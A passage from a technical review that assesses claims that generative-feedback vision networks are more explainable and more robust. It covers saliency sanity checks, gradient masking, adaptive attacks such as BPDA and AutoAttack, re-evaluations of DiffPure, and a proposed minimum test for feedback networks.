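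Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whatever class it starts from, if there are enough filters. For example, if a patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters respond positively, and they add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch. An ordinary gradient may give one of them a positive weight and the other a negative one, and (1, 1) − (1, −1) is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, and in a layer with many filters, enough others remain to add up to the patch.

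Nie and colleagues then tested a trained VGG16. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random, used each method to make a picture for each class, and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also used FGSM to alter a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient picture changed a lot, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures hardly changed, so someone relying on those two would still have seen a panda and had no hint that the network had been fooled.

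When Nie and colleagues randomised the weights of the last, fully connected layers, guided backpropagation produced almost the same pictures. But the trained convolutional layers did determine which image patches appeared in them, so the pictures showed what those layers responded to, much as Predify's reconstructions do.

How far the result applies to CNN-F is less clear. In the random networks, DeconvNet produced only noise until Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, because the record of which positions won the pooling carries the image's details. CNN-F copies that record in its switches. However, it doesn't block negative signals on the way down, so its feedback is closer to the plain gradient, which did depend on the class. But its weights are also trained to rebuild the image, which could make its templates for different classes more alike.

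*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two general tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compares the explanation with the original after each step. If the explanation reflects what the network learned, it should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

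Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations changed when they randomised a network's weights. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM multiplied by it failed. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of an ImageNet network had random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps still highlighted the bird, but the parts marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched the original, which is easy to miss by eye. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the explanations.

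*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the results of these tests also depend on the task. If each image contains one object, the saliency maps of a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. The follow-up therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and passed. This modified test would suit feedback networks, because a decoder trained to rebuild the whole image should show both objects, whichever one the network was trained to name.

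Passing the weight test shows only that an explanation depends on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a transformer with built-in explanations. Randomising the weights produced maps with a low rank correlation to the originals, although another correlation measure found more similarity. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test doesn't establish that. The picture of cat and lawn would also pass, because randomising the weights would change it, yet it gives the grass too much prominence.

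### Feedback that takes part in the decision

Defenders of feedback networks can rightly reply that guided backpropagation makes a picture after the network has answered, whereas a reconstruction enters the next forward pass and so helps cause the answer. In the earlier example, suppose the decoder has learned that cats often sit on grass and rebuilds a as 0.4b. The next pass uses 80% of the old a and 20% of the rebuilt one.

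| Layer's activity | New value of a | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 5 | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 6.0 |
| b set to zero | 1.6 + 0 = 1.6 | 4.8 |
| a set to zero | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.2 |

The grass now affects the answer, so including it in the picture is no longer a mistake. But the picture still shows the grass two and a half times as strongly as the ears, even though removing the ears lowers the score four times as much as removing the grass. The picture also doesn't show that the grass works by making the network predict ears, which a person could only work out by knowing the weights.

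How much the reconstruction influences the decision varies widely among the systems. ORA lost accuracy without its mask, though it answered most images before applying one. GBZ's reconstruction error had almost no effect on its choices, and Pang and colleagues could strengthen an illusory square in the reconstruction without making the answer "square" much more likely. So even if feedback generally affects decisions, a viewer can't tell from that whether the reconstruction affected the decision about a particular image.

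Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, set a stricter standard: the explanation must produce the answer directly, through a simple operation on features that people can interpret. In their PiNets, an encoder and decoder compute a coefficient for every pixel. The score is each pixel's value times its coefficient, summed over the image, apart from a constant and a scale factor. CNN-F's score has a similar form, the overlap between a template and the image plus a bias term, but CNN-F computes its score through many layers, and the template only restates the result. Lobet and Chiaromonte exclude B-cos networks for a similar reason.

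They tested PiNets on generated greyscale images, where the task was to detect whether any of up to four shapes was a triangle. They trained 30 networks of each design and scored the coefficient maps by how well they picked out the triangles and excluded everything else. With a very simple decoder, the networks classified accurately, but their maps scored near chance. The encoder had apparently already computed the answer, and the decoder only spread it over the pixels so that they added up to the right total. Such a map doesn't help anyone understand the answer, even though it produces it exactly.

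A decoder built from transposed convolutions gave much better maps, which beat Grad-CAM's before any tuning. With the best threshold chosen for each method, the basic PiNet lost this advantage, though improved versions matched Grad-CAM. In one improvement, which resembles the feedback in ORA, the network applies its map to the image and produces a second map from the result, and training penalizes differences between the two maps. Networks trained this way lost less accuracy than the basic ones when classifying the filtered image. Networks that also trained on just 25 correct maps got nearly perfect scores.

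However, the scores measure agreement with the triangle's outline, and a network might recognise triangles from a single corner. In that case, a map of the corner would be the more faithful explanation but would score lower.

### Robust networks and image-like gradients

The two claims made for generative feedback would support each other if robust networks were also easier to explain. The main evidence that they are comes from networks without feedback. After adversarial training, the gradients of these networks often look like the object in the image, whereas the gradients of a normally trained network look like noise.

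Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used the directions in which ordinary images vary to explain why robust models have image-like gradients. Suppose two input values, a and b, are equal in every training image. The scores 3a and 1.5a + 1.5b then agree on all of those images. If an attacker raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1, which never happens in an ordinary image, the first score changes by 3 and the second stays the same. Training for robustness therefore favours the second score. Its gradient, (1.5, 1.5), looks more like an image because it points in a direction in which ordinary images vary. They proved that, for very small noise, resistance to unnatural changes is equivalent to having image-like gradients.

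In this example, the picture becomes more natural, but the network also changes and now uses b, which it previously ignored. Adversarial training produces a different network whose workings may be easier to view, but it doesn't make it clearer how the original network decided.

The benefit also has a limit. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level. Beyond that, both similarity and accuracy fell as the networks started ignoring changes that matter. In another test, they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction. Compared with a normal network, the robust one was much less affected by noise on the letter than by noise on the digit. This is better evidence for explanation than a resemblance to images, because the test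 measures what the network responds to.

Srinivas and Fleuret had earlier proposed a link between gradients and generative models. A classifier's scores can serve as unnormalised log-probabilities for images of each class, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z, where f_y is the score for class y and Z is a constant. Every such classifier therefore contains an implicit generative model, though perhaps a bad one. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of a class's score shows how to change the image to make it more typical of that class according to this model.

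They trained versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to make the implicit model better or worse. Score matching trains the gradients to fit the distribution of real images, and anti-score-matching does the reverse. They then generated images by following each network's gradients from random inputs and used a separately trained classifier to label them.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
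|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network that produced by far the worst pictures was a better classifier than the one trained by score matching. Another result is a problem for using such pictures as explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret used gradients to find and remove the pixels that mattered least to the ordinary network. The score-matched network's gradients identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Evidently these gradients contain information about images in general that helps even when they come from a different network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores as explanations.

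*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 ImageNet networks and nine explanation methods. The table gives its results for ResNet-50. The pointing game counts how often the most highlighted pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most highlighted first, and averages the network's remaining confidence, so lower is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order and also averages the confidence, so higher is better.

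| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.15% | 56.25% |
| Pointing game, plain gradient | 64.50% | 86.15% |
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 91.95% | 91.95% |
| Deletion, plain gradient | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Insertion, plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.500 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the plain gradient but made no difference to Grad-CAM, which was better anyway. Someone who only wants to know which part of an image the network uses could use Grad-CAM and avoid the 20-point loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

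The deletion score favours the robust network, while the insertion score favours the ordinary one. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to the networks' confidence. The robust ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary one, and lower confidence reduces both scores whatever the explanation highlights. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score correlated at 0.88. A comparison between a feedback network and a plain one could be misleading for the same reason if feedback changes the network's confidence.

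*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of the claim, arguing that interpretability and robustness reinforce each other. It uses LIME, which explains a prediction by hiding parts of the image and fitting a linear model to the results. The method flags features that look irrelevant, unstable or too influential, then masks them and penalises the network for relying on them. The paper reports substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the method also trains the network on FGSM adversarial examples, which improves robustness even without explanations, so the overall gain isn't good evidence that the explanations caused it.

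The theoretical bound is also incomplete because it leaves out the flagged features, on the grounds that each has only a small gradient. An attacker can still change all of them at once, and changing a thousand pixels with gradients of 0.01 moves a score as far as changing ten pixels with gradients of 1 by the same amount.

### Tests for a particular network

The simplest test is to swap the label that is fed back, for example from "sandal" to "boot", while keeping the image and forward activity fixed, and measure how much the reconstruction changes. In CNN-F this means replacing the class scores and keeping the switches, and in a capsule network it means decoding another class's vector. Swapping the label can't change Predify's reconstruction, because its feedback starts below the class scores. This change should be compared with a baseline, such as the change from using a different image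 with the same label. A large change shows that the reconstruction depends on the label, but not that it gives the reasons for the decision, because a system that displayed one stock photograph per class would also produce a large change.

Editing one part tests the reasons more directly. The experimenter erases the strap from the reconstruction before the next pass and checks whether this lowers the probability of "sandal" more than erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere. A second edit should remove the strap from the layer's own activity, because the two edits can give different results. In the cat and lawn example, erasing the grass from the reconstruction leaves the next score at 6, since only the rebuilt ears enter it, while erasing the grass from the layer lowers the score to 4.8. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring such effects by probabilities or accuracy, because a raw score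 can change without affecting the choice. Filling the gap with something plausible instead of a blank patch would also help.

**Randomising the decoder** tests whether the network's answers depend on its reconstructions. If the answers stay the same with random feedback weights, they don't. If accuracy falls, random feedback may just be disrupting the later passes, so the experimenter should also try feedback from a different image, scaled to the same strength. The reverse test keeps the decoder and randomises the layers that compute the class scores. Predify's reconstructions would not change. CNN-F's would, but the switches might preserve the object's outline, so the comparison should take account of signs, as in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

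Finally, researchers can ask people to predict the network's errors. Ahn and colleagues and Qin and colleagues ran experiments with people, but these addressed other questions. Nourelahi and colleagues regard better human performance on a task as one of the most objective measures of an explanation, but found it too expensive to test for every combination they studied.

A study with human participants should be affordable for a single feedback network. One group would see each image with the network's reconstruction, another would see it with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third would see only the image. A fourth group should see the image with a reconstruction from a separate autoencoder unconnected to the classifier, because a blurry reconstruction may reveal that an image is difficult whichever network made it. All four groups would guess whether the network had answered correctly.

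Even a clear advantage for the first group could come from a cue unrelated to the network's reasons, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. It would be harder for people to predict what the network will answer once the strap is removed. To do that consistently, they would need to know which parts of the picture the network relies on.

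## How hard the robustness claims have been tested

Robustness is easier to measure than explanation, but the result depends on the attack as much as on the network. Gradient masking is the usual reason an attack is too weak, and feedback networks are prone to it because of how they work.

### How a loop hides its gradients

Athalye and colleagues name three causes of masking. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network, so a gradient from a single run is misleading. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, typically ones that feed the output of one pass into the next. Of nine defences accepted at a major conference in 2018, seven masked their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of the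 seven cleaned images with a generative model before classifying them. Their accuracy fell to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on MNIST.

Feedback can cause shattered gradients when it works through switches, as in CNN-F. If a unit has a forward value of 3 and feedback of 0.1, AdaReLU outputs 3. If an attacker pushes the feedback down to −0.1, AdaReLU outputs 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the feedback is zero at both points, because the output changes only when the feedback changes sign. An attacker therefore can't learn from exact gradients that flipping the sign would change the output.

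Running a network for many iterations can also make its gradient less useful to an attacker. Suppose each iteration doubles the effect of a small change. After ten iterations the gradient is 1,024 times as large, which implies that changing one pixel by 8/255 will change the output by 32. No real network responds in proportion over such a range, so the gradient is accurate only for steps far smaller than the attacker's. If each iteration halves the effect instead, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten iterations, and shorter routes from image to answer dominate the gradient. Randomness is less of a concern, since most convolutional feedback networks give the same answer every time, but it matters for GBZ and diffusion models.

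### Remedies and AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) to get around shattered gradients. The attacker runs the network forwards unchanged, but computes the gradient as if the step that shatters it were a smooth function. For AdaReLU, that function could blend the two settings, with a weight that rises along a logistic curve as the feedback goes from negative to positive. With a steepness of 10, the derivative in the example above is about 5.9 instead of zero, so the attacker learns that lowering the feedback lowers the output. When the step is a cleaning stage whose output resembles its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the stage did nothing.

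The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables for long loops. If a loop turns every image into one that a particular generator can produce, the attacker searches among the generator's images. The loop leaves those images unchanged, so the attacker never has to differentiate through it.

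A smooth backward pass doesn't always give a gradient attack what it needs. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) built a classifier that depends on a hard choice between classes. A small step can flip that choice and make the previous gradient useless, so Wang attacked two substitutes, the ordinary classifier inside the network and a copy with a smooth choice in both the forward and backward passes, and tried the resulting images on the real network. The equivalent substitutes for CNN-F would be its first pass and a copy with smooth switches. Huang and colleagues did attack the first pass, which exposed the masking in one of their variants.

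AutoAttack combines several of these precautions. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it consists of two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square, which searches at random. An image counts as robust only if it is still classified correctly under all four attacks. The same paper's results show that testing with Square alone can make a network with no robustness look strong. For a face classifier trained with a privacy method called MID, at an ε of 0.031, each version of PGD left 0.9% of the images correctly classified, FAB left 16.9% and Square left 88.8%, but no image was classified correctly under all four.

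AutoAttack also lowers the measured accuracy of networks with sound gradients. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same adversarial training method gave 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. CNN-F's 48.9% was measured under PGD with only seven steps.

But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and some defences do well against it without being robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) describes one whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11% under an attack designed for it. Optimising a blank picture for the class "cat" had produced cat-like features with this defence, which seemed to show that its gradients were sound. Image-like gradients, often taken as a good sign in feedback networks too, evidently don't rule out gradient masking. Sometimes a defence appears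 robust only because of a bug in its evaluation. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of code in the evaluation of a defence called Sabre, and its robust accuracy dropped to 0%.

### Lessons from thirteen broken defences

Designers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only known tools. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering which attack would suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which is also a reason not to rely on AutoAttack alone.

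Their main advice is to keep the attack simple. The attacker should include the whole defence if it is differentiable, find out which component determines the answer (the label error, for GBZ), and add further terms only when plain gradient descent fails. If gradients remain poor, a gradient-free method may optimise the same loss better. One of the thirteen defences sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero to ruin the gradients. CNN-F's pooling switches unintentionally have a milder version of this effect.

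The attacker's loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success. This is easy to get wrong when a network gives an answer at each iteration. Suppose there are two classes and the network's final answer comes from the second of two iterations. One altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.05 and then 0.60, and another gives it 0.45 both times. The average cross-entropy loss is 1.75 for the first image and 0.80 for the second, so an attack that maximises the average selects the first, even though the network classifies that image correctly and misclassifies the second.

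Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often made networks less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak against the combination. CNN-F beat its adversarially trained baseline, but training and testing both used seven-step PGD, so a network that had learned to resist only weak attacks would have scored just as well.

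### Cleaning images with a predictive coding network

A more recent study shows how much the result can depend on the choice of attack. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) placed a fully connected predictive coding network in front of an ordinary classifier. They held the image fixed until the network settled, then let the pixels change too, to reduce the sum of the squared prediction errors. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.9 and the layer above predicts 0.7, the pixel moves towards 0.7 and the prediction also shifts. The classifier then receives the altered image.

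Ganjidoost and Orchard report improvements in robustness of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. For these figures, they kept only the adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier, so accuracy started at zero. After cleaning, a fully connected classifier got 81% of the MNIST examples right and a convolutional one 84%. On CIFAR-10, they got 48% and 83% right, respectively. The reported improvements match the averages of these pairs, so they are apparently not gains in robust accuracy over a test set.

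All four figures come from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because it makes the smallest change it can, its images lie only just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, where almost any disturbance may push them back. Blurring the images also helped, though on average less than the predictive coding network did. Against FGSM, BIM and PGD the benefit was much smaller, as the error rates of the convolutional classifier show. (Here the images include ones on which the attack failed.)

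| Attack | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 74.0% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, average of the other three | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 100.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average of the other three | 76.1% | 53.2% |

For the other three attacks, Ganjidoost and Orchard give an ε of 0.75 without a unit. It is probably a percentage, since they give another ε as a percentage. That would be about 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method is ineffective against these attacks and leave explaining why to future work.

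The attacker in these experiments targeted only the classifier and didn't know that another network would clean the adversarial examples afterwards. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could use BPDA, which runs the cleaning in the forward pass but treats it as the identity when computing gradients, to search for changes that survive it. If that failed, the attacker could differentiate through the settling process itself. Without such a test, the result shows only that adversarial examples made for one network are fragile when something else alters them. This may be useful against an attacker who can't find out about the cleaning, but it doesn't establish white-box robustness.

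It is also doubtful that the cleaning works by recognising the object. The predictive coding network learned from a tenth of the training images and classified only 22.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly (74.2% on MNIST). Ganjidoost and Orchard expect it to pull an image back to the right class when it classifies the image correctly, and the table above covers only such images. Cleaning did work less well on MNIST images that the network had misclassified, but on CIFAR-10 it worked better for misclassified images. After cleaning, the convolutional classifier got 8% of the Carlini-Wagner examples from these images wrong, against 17.5% of those from correctly classified ones. The sample of misclassified images was small, at 300, but because the network misclassifies most CIFAR-10 images, it may be acting mainly as a smoothing filter.

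### DiffPure and its later evaluations

A much stronger generator has had much harder tests. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model to clean images, in a system called DiffPure. It first adds noise:

noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

If α is 0.9, the image shrinks to 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, several times the size of an attacker's change. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But more noise also erases more of what distinguishes the classes, so the best amount balances these two effects.

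At an ε of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. The test used 512 images. Nie and colleagues computed gradients by the adjoint method, which solves a second equation in reverse to avoid storing every denoising step, and averaged over 20 random draws. Their test was adaptive and far more careful than most, but it still overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

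| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2022, BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| 2022, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% (71.3% with a larger classifier) |
| 2023, re-evaluation | 51.1% |
| 2024, PGD with full gradients and many random draws | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from *ADBM* (2024), whose attack recomputes intermediate steps as needed instead of approximating the gradient. *NADD* (2026) likewise notes that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. The BPDA figure is high for a different reason. BPDA with the identity function treats cleaning as if it did nothing, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that a diffusion model substantially changes even clean images. This version of BPDA is therefore a poor attack on a strong generator, though it is reasonable against a blur.

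Much of the robustness that remained depends on randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a nearly deterministic version, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws and concluded that these systems mostly evade attacks by being unpredictable and can't really remove the attacker's change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that cleaning seldom restores the original image and more often smooths or redirects the change. This counts against the argument that CNN-F's feedback removes an attacker's change, because even a diffusion model, which is a far better generator than CNN-F's transposed weights, does so only to a limited extent.

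*DiffBreak*, by Andre Kassis and two others (2025), corrects errors in earlier gradient calculations and adds an attack that changes images smoothly over large areas. In a later test in *TARO*, by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The attack limits visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so the result can't be ranked with those measured at a per-pixel limit of 8/255. It does show that the defence is largely ineffective against changes that resemble natural variation, which a denoiser isn't trained to remove.

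Wesego and Rooshenas's own cleaner, TARO, is closer to a feedback network. It repeatedly moves the image towards a target that a diffusion model computes from it, much as CNN-F moves its features towards a reconstruction. One version kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker approximated the gradient through the loop with a single step, but 71.1% when AutoAttack used the gradient through the full loop. The second test covered only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points, but the drop is four times that. Another version, with an extra model trained on adversarial examples, still kept 87.5% under the stricter attack, though the extra model may help less against attacks unlike those it was trained on.

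Attacks continue to improve. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) treats AutoAttack as too weak a test of diffusion models because their gradients are masked, and it uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 random draws per step.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main attacks on the systems described so far. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| System | Data and ε | Attack | Could the attack reach the loop? | Baseline | Gain |
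|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F, ordinary training | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 40-step PGD | Yes, with approximate gradients | Plain network, 0.0% | 33.8 |
| CNN-F, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-step PGD, SPSA | Yes, but the lowest figure is from the first pass | Adversarially trained network, 42.3% | 6.6 |
| Predify | ImageNet, various | Targeted BIM, PGD, HopSkipJump | Yes, at least through its answers | Same network before feedback | Slightly fewer successful attacks |
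| Small network of Alamia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, smallest change that works | Targeted PGD, BIM | Yes, ten iterations | Plain network | Larger change needed |
| Capsule detector | SVHN, 0.1 | R-PGD | Yes | Convolutional detector, 99.5% undetected | 2.0 fewer undetected |
| ABS | MNIST, 0.3 | Best of many | Partly, since its search has no exact gradient | Plain network, 0% | 8 |
| GBZ on VGG16 features | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD on the label error | Yes | – | Under 5% accuracy left |
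| Feedback trained to classify (Greco and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 0.05 | FGSM made for another network | No | Recurrent network of equal size | A few points |
| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | AutoAttack | Yes | Plain network, 7% | −1 |
| Predictive coding cleaner | CIFAR-10, probably 2/255 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | No | Same classifier, 23.9% | 22.9, on selected images |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with full gradients | Yes | Undefended network, 0% | 45.8 |
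| TARO without the extra model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack with EOT | Yes | Undefended network, 0% | 71.1 |

Most of the large gains are over undefended networks, whose accuracy falls to almost zero under any competent attack. CNN-F on CIFAR-10 is the only entry in which a feedback loop improves on an adversarially trained network, but the SPSA attack did suspiciously well against the complete system there. The equilibrium propagation network is the only convolutional feedback network in the table that was tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, and feedback did not improve its robustness in that test. The table omits ORA and XCNN because their designers published no adversarial attacks on them.

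### The best networks without feedback

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a version of MeanSparse topped the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. The 98 networks in this category average 53.4% robust and 87.5% clean accuracy. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of an adversarially trained network's features around their average. This is close to what feedback is supposed to do, but MeanSparse needs only one forward pass and no generative model.

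Wang reports 76.4% accuracy under attack for a distance-based classifier attached to another leading network, up from 74.1%, though clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang used a custom set of attacks on a quarter of the test images, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the ranking. TARO's 87.5% is higher still, but it comes from 128 images and a different version of AutoAttack.

CNN-F's 48.9% is below the RobustBench average, even though it was tested against a much weaker attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair because CNN-F dates from 2020, and the leading networks are larger and were usually trained on extra or artificially generated images. But adversarial training had already reached 66.0% under AutoAttack in 2020, with a large network and extra data. The 6.6-point gain from feedback is therefore small compared with the gains from size and data.

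Adding feedback to one of the leading networks would be a more informative test, but nobody appears to have published one. Wang's results suggest that the gain could be smaller there. The same addition raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points in a network that started at 58.0%, but by only about 2 points in each of three stronger networks. The leading networks also have less room to improve than their scores imply. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% robust accuracy and found that people also failed to classify many of the altered images that its best network got wrong. Some of those images no longer clearly show their original class.

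### A minimum test for a feedback network

The failures above suggest four requirements, all of which are feasible on CIFAR-10.

1. Attack the answer after every iteration and the average over iterations, each with its own loss, and try all the resulting images on the answer that the network would actually give. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. For a network that makes five passes, this takes about 20 times the computation of attacking a plain network with the same number of steps (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 for the separate answers, and 5 for the average), plus the cost of the feedback itself. If the network has hard switches, the attacks need smooth substitutes on the way back, and if it is random, each gradient should be an average over many draws.

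2. Add a gradient-free attack on the complete network, such as Square or SPSA, with enough queries for its success rate to level off. If it breaks images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the gradients need more work. If it breaks fewer, that is reassuring but not conclusive, as GBZ showed.

3. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. At an ε of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than chance and a working attack should reach zero well before that. A curve that levels off above zero means that the attack has failed. Huang and colleagues' published figures for the ordinarily trained CNN-F stop at an ε of 0.1, well before accuracy reached zero.

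4. Give the baseline the same losses and computation. If the feedback network trains on a reconstruction loss, the baseline should have a decoder and the same loss during training, even if it discards the decoder afterwards. If the feedback network makes five passes, the baseline should be a deeper network, or a recurrent one without reconstruction, that costs as much to run. Both should go through adversarial training with an attack strong enough for the feedback network, and the attacker should spend as much effort on one as on the other.
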